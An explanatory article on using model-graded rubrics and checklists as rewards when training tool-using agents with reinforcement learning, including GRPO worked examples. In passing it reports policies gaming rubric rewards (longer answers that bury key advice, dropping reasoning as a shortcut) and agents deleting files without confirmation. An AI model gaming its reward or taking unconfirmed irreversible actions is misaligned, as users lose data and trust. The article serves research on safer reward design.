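# Model-Graded Rubrics and Checklists for Tool Calls in Agent Reinforcement Learning

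## What is a model-graded rubric, and why use one to train agents?

A rubric is a written set of criteria for scoring behaviour. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement, where a rubric turns an examiner's tacit sense of quality into standards that somebody else can apply. With a model-graded rubric, a language model (the grader) reads what another model wrote or did and decides whether it meets each criterion, or "item". A formula then combines these decisions into one number. A checklist is the simplest kind of rubric, in which every item is a yes-or-no question.

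Researchers first used such rubrics mainly to compare finished models. More recently, they have also used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. This appeals to people who train AI agents because much of what an agent does has no single right answer that a program could check.

### How an agent acts

In this setting, an agent is a language model with access to tools, which are functions that software outside the model can run. A user sends a request, and the model generates text in response. If that text contains a tool call (the name of a tool and the arguments to pass to it), the surrounding program runs the tool and appends the output, called the observation, to the conversation. The model then uses the observation to generate more text, which may include another tool call. When the model writes a message without a tool call, the program delivers that message as the reply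 and the loop ends. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) implements this loop in eight lines of code.

A step is one action and the observation that follows it, and a turn is all the steps between two user messages. The trajectory is the full record of requests, reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and the final reply.

An AI office assistant, for example, might have tools to list, read and delete files and to send email. A user asks it to delete the unnecessary files in a project folder and email a summary to the company's accountant, who works for an outside firm. The assistant lists the folder, opens a few documents, deletes some, sends the email and reports that it has finished. The user hasn't said which files are unnecessary, and an old contract may be clutter or the only copy. The email is risky for a different reason, because anything the assistant includes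 in it leaves the company.

The first half of this request resembles a real test case in *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents with rubrics. In that case, a user asks the agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most of the comparison models deleted files without checking first, despite the risk of permanent loss, while the model trained with *RUBAS* asked for confirmation. This single case illustrates the behaviour but doesn't show how often agents do it.

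### What reinforcement learning does with a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores and doesn't require demonstrations of the right behaviour. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task, and each sampled attempt is called a rollout. Something scores the rollout, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely.

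A score of 0.66 means little until one knows what to expect on that task. Older methods train an additional network to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, drops that network and compares several rollouts of the same task with one another. The advantage of rollout *i* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

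A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the office assistant attempts its task four times, and a grader hands out these rewards:

| Rollout | What the assistant did | Reward | Distance from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asked before deleting; sent a discreet, accurate summary; long-winded reply | 0.90 | +0.40 | +1.3 |
| B | Deleted without asking; sent a discreet, accurate summary; brief reply | 0.66 | +0.16 | +0.5 |
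| C | Asked before deleting; pasted payroll figures into an inaccurate summary; long-winded reply | 0.34 | −0.16 | −0.5 |
| D | Deleted without asking; pasted payroll figures into an inaccurate summary; brief reply | 0.10 | −0.40 | −1.3 |

The mean is 0.50. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, is about 0.30. Dividing each distance by it gives the last column. The update makes the text of rollout A more probable and that of rollout D less probable, and it shifts the other two by smaller amounts. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Real groups are bigger than this one. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question.

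Rollout B deleted files without asking and still scored above average, so the update reinforces every step in it, including the deletion. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO with a single reward per run gives every step of that run the same advantage, and that a group with identical rewards provides no learning signal. If all four rollouts had deleted files without asking and scored 0.66, every advantage would be zero.

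Near-ties cause a different problem. If three rollouts score 0.50 and the fourth scores 0.52, the standard deviation is less than 0.01, and the fourth rollout receives an advantage of +1.7. That is more than rollout A earned for behaving much better than the others in its group. If the extra 0.02 was only noise in the grader's judgement, the policy learns from that noise. Lambert describes a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, for a related reason: dividing gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

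An outcome reward is a single score for the finished attempt, while a process reward scores each step. *DeepSeekMath* tried both on mathematics. In its process version, the advantage of each piece of text is the sum of the normalised rewards from that step onward. If the assistant were trained this way, a bad mark for the deletion would count against the deletion and the file-reading that led up to it, but not against an email sent afterwards. Process rewards did better in those experiments, but the result may not transfer to tool calls, which are harder to mark in isolation than lines of algebra.

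### Why not match a reference answer, or ask for one grade?

The easiest reward to compute comes from comparing the agent's work with a stored solution, either by checking the final answer or by checking that the sequence of tool calls matches a reference sequence. This works well for a calculation, or for a lookup with one correct set of arguments, but it can penalise better behaviour in the office assistant. If the reference run lists the folder, deletes three files and sends an email, an assistant that reads the files first or stops to ask the user fails the match. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which presents a checklist method for tool-using agents, notes that realistic tasks include asking clarifying questions, keeping a helpful tone and offering suggestions, none of which has a reference string.

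The obvious alternative to a rubric is to show a capable model the whole attempt and ask for one overall score. This works for open-ended tasks, but the grader has to choose its own criteria, and a score of 8 out of 10 doesn't show what earned it. The grader can also miss gross failures. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a large model graded two Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?" from 0 to 100. It gave 100 to both the correct translation and a jumble of fragments from several languages. When the same model used a two-item checklist, which asked whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate and complete translation, the scores were 95.2 and 0. The single-score grader did catch a garbled answer to another question, so it can detect such failures, but not reliably,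 which is a problem when its scores are used as a reward.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI based a precursor of the current methods on the same observation. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), they found that models classify specific points, such as whether a text contains an apology, more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. They therefore split their refusal policy into yes-or-no propositions, had a model estimate the probability that each was true, and added a weighted sum of these estimates to the reward during reinforcement learning.

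### From a list of items to a reward

Two methods from July 2025 spread the idea well beyond refusals, and much of the later work on agents builds on them. The more direct is that of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each prompt *x* comes with *k* items, each with a weight *w_j* and a check *c_j* that returns 1 if the response *y* satisfies the item and 0 if it does not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

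r(x, y) = Σ_j w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ_j w_j

Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. The older exact-match reward is a special case of this formula, where the rubric has only one item, "the answer matches the known solution". Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give a very similar general form, in which item scores need not be binary.

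The rewards in the table above come from this formula. The rubric behind them has four items, with weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to their four categories of item:

- the assistant asks before deleting any file whose importance is unclear (essential, 1.0);
- the email contains nothing confidential that the accountant does not need (pitfall, 0.9);
- the summary correctly states which files the assistant removed (important, 0.7);
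- the reply to the user is brief (optional, 0.3).

The weights add up to 2.9. Rollout B fails the first item and passes the rest, so it earns 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66.

Under explicit aggregation, the grader judges each item separately and a formula combines the results into one score. Under implicit aggregation, the grader sees the response together with the whole rubric and returns one mark from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. The grader still uses the items as a guide to what to look for, but it decides how much weight to give each one.

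Gunjal and colleagues tested both on medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each. Stronger models wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer. For a question on how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis, one essential item requires a recommendation of about 150 mEq over the first four hours, and another item is for explaining why only a partial correction is safe. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, produced 16 responses per prompt. GPT-4o-mini graded them, and GRPO used the grades to update the policy.

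The headline result, which Gunjal and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with scoring criteria by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The baseline in both cases is training on a direct 1-to-10 mark from a grader with no rubric. That flatters the rubric somewhat, because its author had seen a reference answer and the baseline grader had not. A smaller medical experiment allows fairer comparisons:

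| Reward in training | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One overall mark | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, implicit aggregation | 32.0% | 35.9% |

These are scores on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts. Training with rubrics scored about eight points higher than training without them when neither used a reference, and about four points higher when both did. Training on rubrics written by human experts scored 34.8%, no better than training on model-written rubrics with references. HealthBench also scores by rubric, which may favour a policy trained on rubrics, but the policy also improved on the multiple-choice test, which suggests it learned more than a format.

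Implicit aggregation did best overall, which slightly weakens the case against single grades because this method also ends in one. Much of the benefit probably comes from telling the grader what matters, and less from adding up items. Gunjal and colleagues consider the fixed weighted sum easier to interpret and control but brittle, and say the choice depends on the application. They also found that a short generic rubric for all prompts did worse than prompt-specific ones.

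Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist feedback method starts from the same premise but trains differently. For each of 130,000 user instructions, small models first wrote responses of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter model then listed the ways a response could fail, as yes-or-no questions weighted by importance. The same model scored each response on each question from 0 to 100, and the method averages 25 of these scores to reduce noise. Where a short program can check an item exactly, such as whether the text contains a given keyword, the program's result is averaged in too.

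The researchers then trained the model on a fixed set of responses instead of using online reinforcement learning. They sampled two responses per instruction from the starting model, once, and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item. They labelled the higher-scoring response "chosen" and the other "rejected", and trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected one. The checklist therefore never graded anything the policy produced during training. This makes the process simpler and probably safer, because the policy can't learn, over thousands of fresh attempts, to produce responses that score well without being good. It also means the results can't show how well a checklist works in online reinforcement learning, where the policy could learn to do this.

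Within those limits, the study offers a clean comparison of grading with and without a checklist. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, satisfied 78.1% of requirements on InFoBench, an instruction-following test. Training on checklist feedback raised this to 84.1%. Training with the same 72-billion-parameter grader, again averaging 25 scores but without a checklist, lowered the starting model's result to 76.1%. Of the methods in the study, only checklist feedback improved results on all five benchmarks.

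The title claims more than the results show, because reward models, which learn from human comparisons to output one score, did better on some tests. Training with one of them, Skywork, reached a 44.8% win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, against 36.2% for checklists. The safety figures matter more for agents. On the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether a scoring method prefers the better of two responses, Skywork chose correctly 93.0% of the time and checklist scores 71.4%. A checklist of what the user asked for won't include an instruction to refuse the request unless someone adds one. Viswanathan and colleagues say they did not design the method as a substitute for safety training.

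### When the thing graded is an action

Both methods graded text responses, and Gunjal and colleagues list tool use among the settings that still need testing. The same formula applies to tool use, but the grader has to look at different things.

A grader can see all of a text response by reading it, but a tool call has effects elsewhere that the final reply may describe badly or leave out. The assistant could truthfully end any of the four rollouts above with "I have tidied the folder and emailed your accountant", whether or not it had asked first or pasted in the payroll figures. To tell the rollouts apart, the grader needs the calls, their arguments and the observations that came back. A call may also be impossible to judge without the steps before it. For example, deleting a file called `draft_v2` is harmless if `draft_v3` contains everything in it, but only an earlier read could have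 established that. Order matters too. A caveat can come in the first or last paragraph of a response, but a request for permission has to come before the deletion.

Training also requires an environment in which the agent can act. Online reinforcement learning involves a very large number of attempts, many of them bad, and companies won't offer their real files and mailboxes for this. Building realistic copies of many tools is expensive. Zhang and colleagues instead had a language model simulate more than 5,000 tools, replaying recorded outputs where they were available and inventing plausible ones where they were not. In such a setup, a model may both generate the result of an action and grade it, and an error in either step affects the reward.

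Averaging the items is another problem. In a medical answer, a weighted sum that lets a clear layout offset a missing explanation is crude but tolerable, because a reader can still ask a follow-up question. Rollout B made an irreversible deletion, but its discreet email, accurate summary and short reply still earned it two-thirds of the marks and a positive advantage. Raising the weight of the first item would help, but with any finite weight, enough minor items could still offset the deletion.

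## What does a rubric for tool calls contain, and how does it become a number?

Each of the four items in the office assistant's rubric was one sentence long. That is enough for a reader, but training requires more detail because a grader may apply the same item to thousands of different runs, and a program has to turn the answers into a reward. Each item must also specify which part of the run counts as evidence and what happens to the rest of the score if a run fails the item.

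### One checklist item, field by field

Zhang and colleagues print a complete item from their checklist method, for a conversation about a van whose payments exceed the user's $500 target. The agent should suggest something cheaper and should not go on to write a caption for the van.

| Field | Purpose | Content in the van item |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Points to the passage in a reference run that the item came from | The reply that mentions the $500 target |
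| Focus | Names the kind of step to look at | The final reply |
| Question | Poses the item as a yes-or-no question | Does the agent propose cheaper options instead of writing the caption? |
| Pass condition | Defines a yes | At least one way to lower the cost, and no caption or hashtags |
| Failure examples | Lists typical ways to fail | Writes the caption anyway; offers no alternative |
| Strictness | Determines whether a failure ends the conversation | Yes |
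| Dependency | Lists items that the agent must satisfy earlier | Item D1 |
| Weight | Sets the item's share of the turn's score | 0.2 |

The grader receives only the first five fields, along with the conversation so far. Its instructions are to first restate the question, then check that the part named under "focus" exists, compare that part with the pass condition, and finally go through the failure examples one at a time. It may answer "true" only if the pass condition is fully met and none of the failure examples applies.

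The training code uses the other three fields. The weights in each turn add up to 1. A turn's score is the total weight of the items the agent satisfied, and the run's score is the average of its turn scores. An item counts only if the items it depends on were satisfied at an earlier step. The labelling rules allow dependencies only on tool results, so D1 is probably a check that the agent had obtained the payment figure. This rule also makes it awkward to express "the user agreed before the deletion", unless the agent asks for agreement through a tool.

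When the agent fails a strict item, the program stops the run, because the user's messages in training come from a recorded conversation and the next one may make no sense if the agent has gone off course. The agent loses 0.2 for failing the van item but can still earn the other 0.8 for that turn. As the formula is written, the average covers only the turns that took place, so stopping early doesn't in itself lower the score.

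Prohibitions also fit this scheme poorly. An item earns credit at the step where it changes from unsatisfied to satisfied, and the formula assumes that this happens once. That holds for "has opened the contract", but "sends nothing confidential" can be true of the first email and false of the second, and the formula has no term for removing the credit. The van item avoids this problem by attaching its prohibition to the final reply, after which nothing more can happen in that turn.

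GPT-5 wrote the checklists from existing runs, at about $0.10 per run. Its instructions were to test one observable condition per item, leave out matters of style, accept any procedure that reaches the same verifiable result, and set no limit on the number of tool calls. These rules are sensible for measuring whether an agent did what the user requested, but they give GPT-5 no reason to add an item about harm. If the assistant in a run had deleted files without asking, and the user had not told it to ask, the checklist would probably not check whether it asked.

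### A rubric built around safety

*RUBAS* bases its rubric on the ways an agent can cause harm. The rubric has four dimensions, and the items in each are filled-in templates. For example, the rubric writer turns a template for required tools into an item by inserting the name of a search tool.

| Dimension | Item templates |
|---|---|
| Tool choice | Required tools; forbidden tools; rules on which tool must come before another, or first, or last; limits on total calls and on calls to one tool |
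| Arguments | Minimum and maximum values; forbidden text, such as passwords or card numbers |
| Final response | Whether the agent must refuse; forbidden text; shortest and longest permitted reply |
| Helpfulness | Tools the agent must call at least a given number of times; values their outputs must contain; text the reply must contain |

GPT-5.1 chooses the relevant templates for each task and fills them in. A later check discards any rubric that refers to nonexistent tool parameters.

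The reward comes from two averages. Within dimension *i*, *p_i* is the weighted share of items that the run satisfies, and the dimension's score is

r_i = 2p_i − 1

so satisfying everything gives 1, half gives 0 and nothing gives −1. The rubric score is the weighted average of the dimensions:

R = Σ_i w_i · r_i / Σ_i w_i

The weights *w_i* depend on whether the task is harmful, sensitive, or benign. A harmful task is one the agent should not carry out. A sensitive task has a legitimate goal, but mistakes could have serious consequences. A benign task carries little risk.

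| Dimension | Harmful task | Sensitive task | Benign task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Arguments | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Final response | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

If a task's rubric leaves out a dimension, that dimension gets a weight of zero. The researchers also tried letting a model choose the weights for each task. Across three trained models, fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher than model-chosen weights, and utility scores between 1.0 point lower and 0.8 points higher. The researchers kept the fixed weights because these differences are small and fixed weights are easier to reproduce.

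The 2p − 1 mapping matters because *RUBAS* combines the rubric score with fixed penalties, and the score's scale determines how severe those penalties are in comparison. The mapping alone would have no effect on GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, so doubling every reward and subtracting 1 leaves every advantage the same.

A run that hits the token limit before the agent stops gets −0.5, and its rubric is never scored. That equals the score of a finished run that satisfied a quarter of its items by weight. A finished run can also score lower than an unfinished one. On a harmful task, an agent that calls forbidden tools and complies in its reply could score −1 on both tool choice and final response. Even with full marks for arguments, its total would be −0.83. An agent that made the same calls and then ran out of tokens would get −0.5, so GRPO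 would assign it a higher advantage.

The other penalty subtracts 0.6 from a finished run's score if the reasoning before its final response is empty. The researchers added it because the policy might drop its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety items. On this scale, the penalty lowers the score as much as failing 30% of the items by weight.

The last mechanism is the non-negotiable item. If a run fails one, the whole dimension containing it gets a penalty score, no matter how many other items in that dimension the run satisfied. *RUBAS* doesn't specify the size of this penalty, so the calculations below assume −1, the lowest score a dimension can otherwise get.

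### What code can check and what needs a grader

A short program can check nearly every template in the table above. The record of a run lists each tool call with its arguments, so a program can look up whether the agent called a forbidden tool, whether one call came before another, or whether an amount was under 1,000. The only exception in *RUBAS* is refusal. Keyword rules miss indirect refusals and misclassify safe clarification requests as refusals, so *RUBAS* uses a small safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, to detect refusals.

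Zhang and colleagues instead use a model to grade every item, including those that code could check, such as whether the agent called a named tool with a given parameter. The model has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Unlike an exact comparison, it can accept a value that is close enough or a different route to the same result.

Other work on tool use also includes both scoring by code and scoring by a grader. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026), which trains agents on workflows in Atlassian's business software, uses code to compute every reward from the record of tool calls, including nested argument values and the order of the calls. This takes less than a second and needs no live service. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) has a grader score each criterion between 0 and 1. The criteria fall into four categories: whether the agent fulfilled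 the task, chose appropriate tools, based its claims on their outputs and set the parameters accurately. A program could check some parameters, but it would struggle to judge whether a claim follows from a tool's output.

Code is fast, gives the same answer every time, and isn't affected by persuasive wording. But it checks the form of an action, when the concern is usually its meaning. For this reason, the instructions for writing *RUBAS* rubrics warn against banning short phrases. A rule against the word "drugs", for example, would penalise an agent for replying that it can't help with drugs. The instructions instead recommend patterns that match concrete traces of a harmful act, such as an exact command or a transfer of a given sum from a given account. These patterns rarely match innocent text, but an agent could probably avoid many of them by wording the same content differently.

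In *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026), text patterns and a small classifier check a financial assistant's replies for breaches of the rules on financial advice. In one example, an adviser asked whether a client had made any large withdrawals. The assistant reported one of $500,000, then added that the client might be losing confidence in the market and recommended monitoring her emotional state. The reply passed the checks because it contained no promised returns or stock tips, but it was still non-compliant because the assistant had invented a motive for the client.

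A single rubric can use both kinds of check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. For a checkable item, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a time or a list, and code compares it with the correct one. The model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy it. Other items go to a grader, which awards 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers also forbid reducing a complicated judgement to a true-or-false value for code to "verify", since the model would still be making the judgement. In their audits, fewer bad responses passed when code checks were combined with hidden answers. The same division should suit tool calls, whose arguments are already structured and often need no extraction.

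How an item is checked also affects how much its weight counts. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define an item's reward gain as its average score on responses that truly satisfy it minus its average score on responses that don't. The item's effective weight is its assigned weight multiplied by this gain. If a grader passes 95% of the emails that contain nothing confidential, but also 45% of those that leak something, the gain is 0.5. An item checked by code that never errs has a gain of 1, so if both items have a weight of 2, the confidentiality item has half as much influence on the average reward. A rubric that mixes the two kinds of check may therefore give more influence to the items that code can verify, even if its designer considered the others just as important.

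Rescaling the items to give them equal gains made results worse in most of the tests that Fan and colleagues report. With confidence scores from a 7-billion-parameter grader, the share of groups of text responses ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, even though the rescaling used the true labels. One reason is that dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that item. Limiting how far any one item could separate two responses worked better.

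### Scoring the office assistant

The office assistant's task is sensitive in the *RUBAS* sense, since the request is legitimate but a deletion may be permanent. Suppose the assistant has to ask for permission through a tool called `request_confirmation`, so that asking leaves a trace in the record. In one run it lists the folder, opens several files, deletes three without asking, and sends the accountant a discreet email. It then tells the user that the folder is tidy, without naming the deleted files. A rubric in the style of *RUBAS*, with equal weights for the items within a dimension, might look like this:

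| Dimension (weight) | Item | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool choice (2.5) | Lists the folder before any deletion | Code | Pass |
| | Opens at least one file before any deletion | Code | Pass |
| | Deletes no more than five files | Code | Pass |
| | Calls `request_confirmation` before any deletion | Code | Fail |
| Arguments (2.0) | Sends email only to the accountant's address | Code | Pass |
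| | Puts nothing confidential in the email that the accountant doesn't need | Grader | Pass |
| Final response (1.5) | Makes no claim that the tool outputs contradict | Grader | Pass |
| | Stays under 2,000 characters | Code | Pass |
| Helpfulness (2.5) | Sends the accountant a summary | Code and grader | Pass |
| | Tells the user which files it deleted | Code | Fail |

This rubric uses a grader more often than *RUBAS* would. A program could search the email for card numbers, but it couldn't easily tell which project details an outside accountant needs. For the confirmation item, code can verify that a request came before the deletion, but not that it described the files clearly enough for the user to decide.

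The run satisfies three of the four items on tool choice, so that dimension scores 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. Arguments and final response score 1 each, and helpfulness, with one item of two, scores 0. The total is

R = (2.5 × 0.5 + 2.0 × 1 + 1.5 × 1 + 2.5 × 0) / 8.5 = 4.75 / 8.5 = 0.56

Now suppose the designer marks the confirmation item as non-negotiable. Tool choice drops from 0.5 to −1, and the total becomes

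R = (2.5 × (−1) + 2.0 × 1 + 1.5 × 1 + 2.5 × 0) / 8.5 = 1.0 / 8.5 = 0.12

The score is still positive even though the assistant broke a supposedly non-negotiable rule. But GRPO only uses how a score compares with those of other runs of the same task, so the sign alone doesn't matter. If three otherwise identical runs ask for confirmation first, they each score 0.71, and the run that didn't ask gets an advantage of −1.7. It would get the same advantage with a score of 0.56, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. So when runs differ on only one item, making that item non-negotiable doesn't change the advantage.

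It also matters when the runs differ in other ways. Suppose none of the four runs asks for confirmation, and three of them also fail both items on arguments. Those three score −0.35, so the run at 0.12 receives an advantage of +1.7, which reinforces its unconfirmed deletions.

On sensitive tasks, two different failures can also get the same score, because tool choice and helpfulness have equal weight. An assistant that skips confirmation but does everything else perfectly scores −1 on tool choice and 1 on the other dimensions, for a total of 3.5/8.5, or 0.41. An assistant that is perfectly safe but satisfies none of the helpfulness items also gets 0.41, so GRPO does not favor either one. After a non-negotiable failure in tool choice, the best possible score is 0 on harmful tasks and 0.78 on benign tasks.

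*GDPO* (2026) proposes a change to GRPO that would often break such ties. It normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, which preserves differences that a single sum can hide. In a tool-calling experiment, this improved both the format and the correctness of the calls. With the four dimensions here, however, it would rank the two assistants by how rare each one's failure was in the group. If most runs in a group deleted without asking and only one was unhelpful, the unhelpful run would rank lower.

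### When one failure should decide the score

Gunjal and colleagues tell their rubric writer that an item is essential if its "omission invalidates the response". Their weighted sum doesn't enforce this, because a response that omits an essential item still earns credit for the other items it meets.

*RUBAS* limits the damage to one dimension. A veto over the whole score goes further. *CARE* (2026), which adds veto items to stop a policy from exploiting its rubric, multiplies the ordinary rubric score by the result of every veto item:

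r_veto = r × s_1 × s_2 × … × s_m

Each *s* is 1 if the response satisfies the veto item and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure reduces the reward to zero. This works when zero is the lowest possible score. On the *RUBAS* scale, zero is in the middle, so multiplying by it would raise a run's score from −0.35 to 0. A whole-score veto on that scale would have to assign −1 directly.

| Treatment of the confirmation item | Score of the run above | Best possible score without confirmation |
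|---|---|---|
| Ordinary item | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Non-negotiable within its dimension | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Veto over the whole score | −1 | −1 |

With the first two treatments, an assistant can make up for an unconfirmed deletion with good work elsewhere. With a full veto, it can't.

The best evidence that policies exploit such trade-offs comes from medical text. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter model on a weighted sum of rubric items. The model's score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, its answers were four times as long and often buried the important advice.

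The researchers could see the incentive before training began. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Anyone designing a rubric for tool calls could run a similar test with little effort by removing the confirmation step from a good run and comparing the two scores.

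Keeping the wording of the medical criteria but grouping them, so that each group counted only if all of its items held, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also gives each group a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the kind of rubric used in training, which is clearly better than the weighted sum on both measures but still far below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. A model did all of this scoring, including against the physicians' criteria. The reward still adds up credit across the two to five groups per prompt, so credit from one group can partly offset failure in another.

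For tool calls, Liu offers a more direct comparison. The reward for the financial assistant has four parts, for format, correctness, efficiency and compliance. Correctness is a product:

correctness = (no invented tool names) × (share of required tools called) × (accuracy of parameters)

The first factor is 0 or 1. If the assistant calls two of three required tools with 90% accurate parameters, it scores 0.6, and if it also invents a tool name, it scores 0. When Liu replaced the product with a sum and kept the rest of the reward, tool errors rose from 15% to 22% and completed tasks fell by eight percentage points. The policy had learned to offset wrong tools with accurate parameters. This is a single-author study tested on 500 queries from one company's domain, but few other studies isolate the choice between a product and a sum for tool calls.

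The efficiency part can conflict with a safety item. It deducts marks for every step beyond the shortest reference run, partly to discourage redundant requests for confirmation. If the reference for the office task had four steps and didn't include a confirmation, an assistant that asked for one would lose a quarter of its efficiency score.

For compliance, Liu uses a penalty of −10, while the other three parts add up to at most 3. A run that breaks the rules but is otherwise perfect therefore scores −7, below any run that keeps them. This works almost like a veto, but GRPO normalizes scores within each group, which limits the effect of a larger penalty. Suppose that in a group of eight, four runs score 3, three score 2, and one breaks the rules and scores −7. The advantages are +0.5, +0.2 and −2.6. With a penalty of −5, the rule-breaking run would score −2 and its advantage would be −2.5,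 which is hardly different. The larger penalty mostly affects the runs that score 2, whose advantage rises from 0 to +0.2 because the −7 pulls the group average below 2. Liu found that −5 was insufficient and that −20 brought no further gain over −10. Ranking alone doesn't explain why −5 was insufficient, because that penalty already puts every violation below all compliant runs.

With a full veto, the policy learns nothing when every run in the group deletes files without asking, because all of them score −1 and identical rewards provide no learning signal. This is better than reinforcing the least bad deletion, but the assistant can learn to ask for confirmation only if at least one run in the group does so.

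Vetoes also make grading mistakes more damaging. If a grader wrongly fails an ordinary item with 5% of the weight, the run loses 5% of its marks, but if the item is a veto, the run loses everything. With four veto items, each wrongly failed 5% of the time and independently of the others, almost one faultless run in five would get the lowest possible score. Yu and colleagues soften this slightly by letting a response get partial credit on one essential item and still keep its score, though failing any essential item outright reduces the reward to zero. For an agent, the safest vetoes are probably those that code can check from the record, such as whether a confirmation request came before the first deletion. Whether that request was clear enough is better left as an ordinary item, unless the grader has proved very reliable at judging it.

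## Should the reward go to the single tool call or to the whole run?

A veto on unconfirmed deletions lowers the score of the whole run. GRPO then makes everything in that run less probable, including the steps in which the assistant listed the folder, read the contract and wrote a discreet email. A penalty on the deletion alone would not penalize those useful steps, but the training code would have to attach rewards to single steps. Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether step-level rewards help.

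Zhang and colleagues separate two choices. The first is how finely the grader judges behaviour, with either a single verdict on the task or a verdict on each of many items. The second is the assignment level, meaning whether the reward goes to the whole trajectory, each turn or each step. The choices are independent, so a grader can check ten items while the training code adds the results into one number for the run, as it did with the office assistant's rubric. A grader can also give one overall mark to each tool call. Zhang and colleagues recommend many items and a single reward per run, and they base this on an experiment that varied only the assignment level.

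### How a checklist item pays a step

In this method, the grader rechecks the turn's checklist after every step and gives credit for each item at the step where it becomes satisfied.

Suppose the office assistant lists the folder (step 1), opens the contract (step 2), deletes three files without asking (step 3), emails the accountant a summary (step 4) and replies to the user (step 5). The item "sends the accountant a summary", which depends on "has obtained the folder listing", becomes true at step 4, so step 4 gets the credit.

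This rule gives no credit to the steps that prepared the email. For step-level training, Zhang and colleagues therefore "backfill" the credit, also giving it to any earlier step at which the item's dependencies were already met but the item was still unsatisfied. Here, steps 2, 3 and 4 all qualify.

The code then compares rollouts at one of three levels:

| Assignment level | What the code compares across rollouts | Which text receives the advantage |
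|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The average of the turn scores | Everything the agent wrote in the run |
| Turn | The score on the same turn | Everything the agent wrote in that turn |
| Step | Whether each rollout satisfied the same item | The steps at which that item was still open |

At step level, the advantage for one item is the backfilled credit (1 or 0) minus the share of rollouts in the group that satisfied the item. If half the rollouts sent a summary, steps 2, 3 and 4 each get +0.5 for this item. In a rollout that never sent one, every step where the item was open gets −0.5. When several items are open at the same step, the code takes their weighted average.

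For any one item, then, every step in the window gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. The unconfirmed deletion at step 3 gets +0.5 for an email it did nothing to send. Step-level reward in this method limits which steps an item can affect, but it doesn't judge each tool call. Other methods do, so the results below cover both kinds of step-level reward.

### Fast learning, then collapse

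Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reward assigned at the step, turn, or trajectory level, and tracked its reward on held-out conversations. The model improved fastest at first with step-level reward, followed by turn-level and then trajectory-level reward. But training collapsed earlier and more severely with finer assignment, while the trajectory-level run stayed more stable and kept improving.

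They attribute this to noise from the grader, which still makes random errors on yes-or-no items, and from the simulated tools, which add errors of their own. Rewarding smaller parts of the run brings these errors into the updates more often, and comparison within the group can magnify them. A reward for the whole run averages many items, so some of the errors cancel.

That is plausible but incomplete. Averaging 20 equally weighted items reduces independent grading errors by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20, but it reduces the effect of any single item by a factor of 20, so the total becomes steadier but no more informative about a particular step. They also state in their appendix that they replaced the standard deviation in GRPO's denominator with 1. If they did so in this comparison too, dividing by a small standard deviation can't have magnified the noise.

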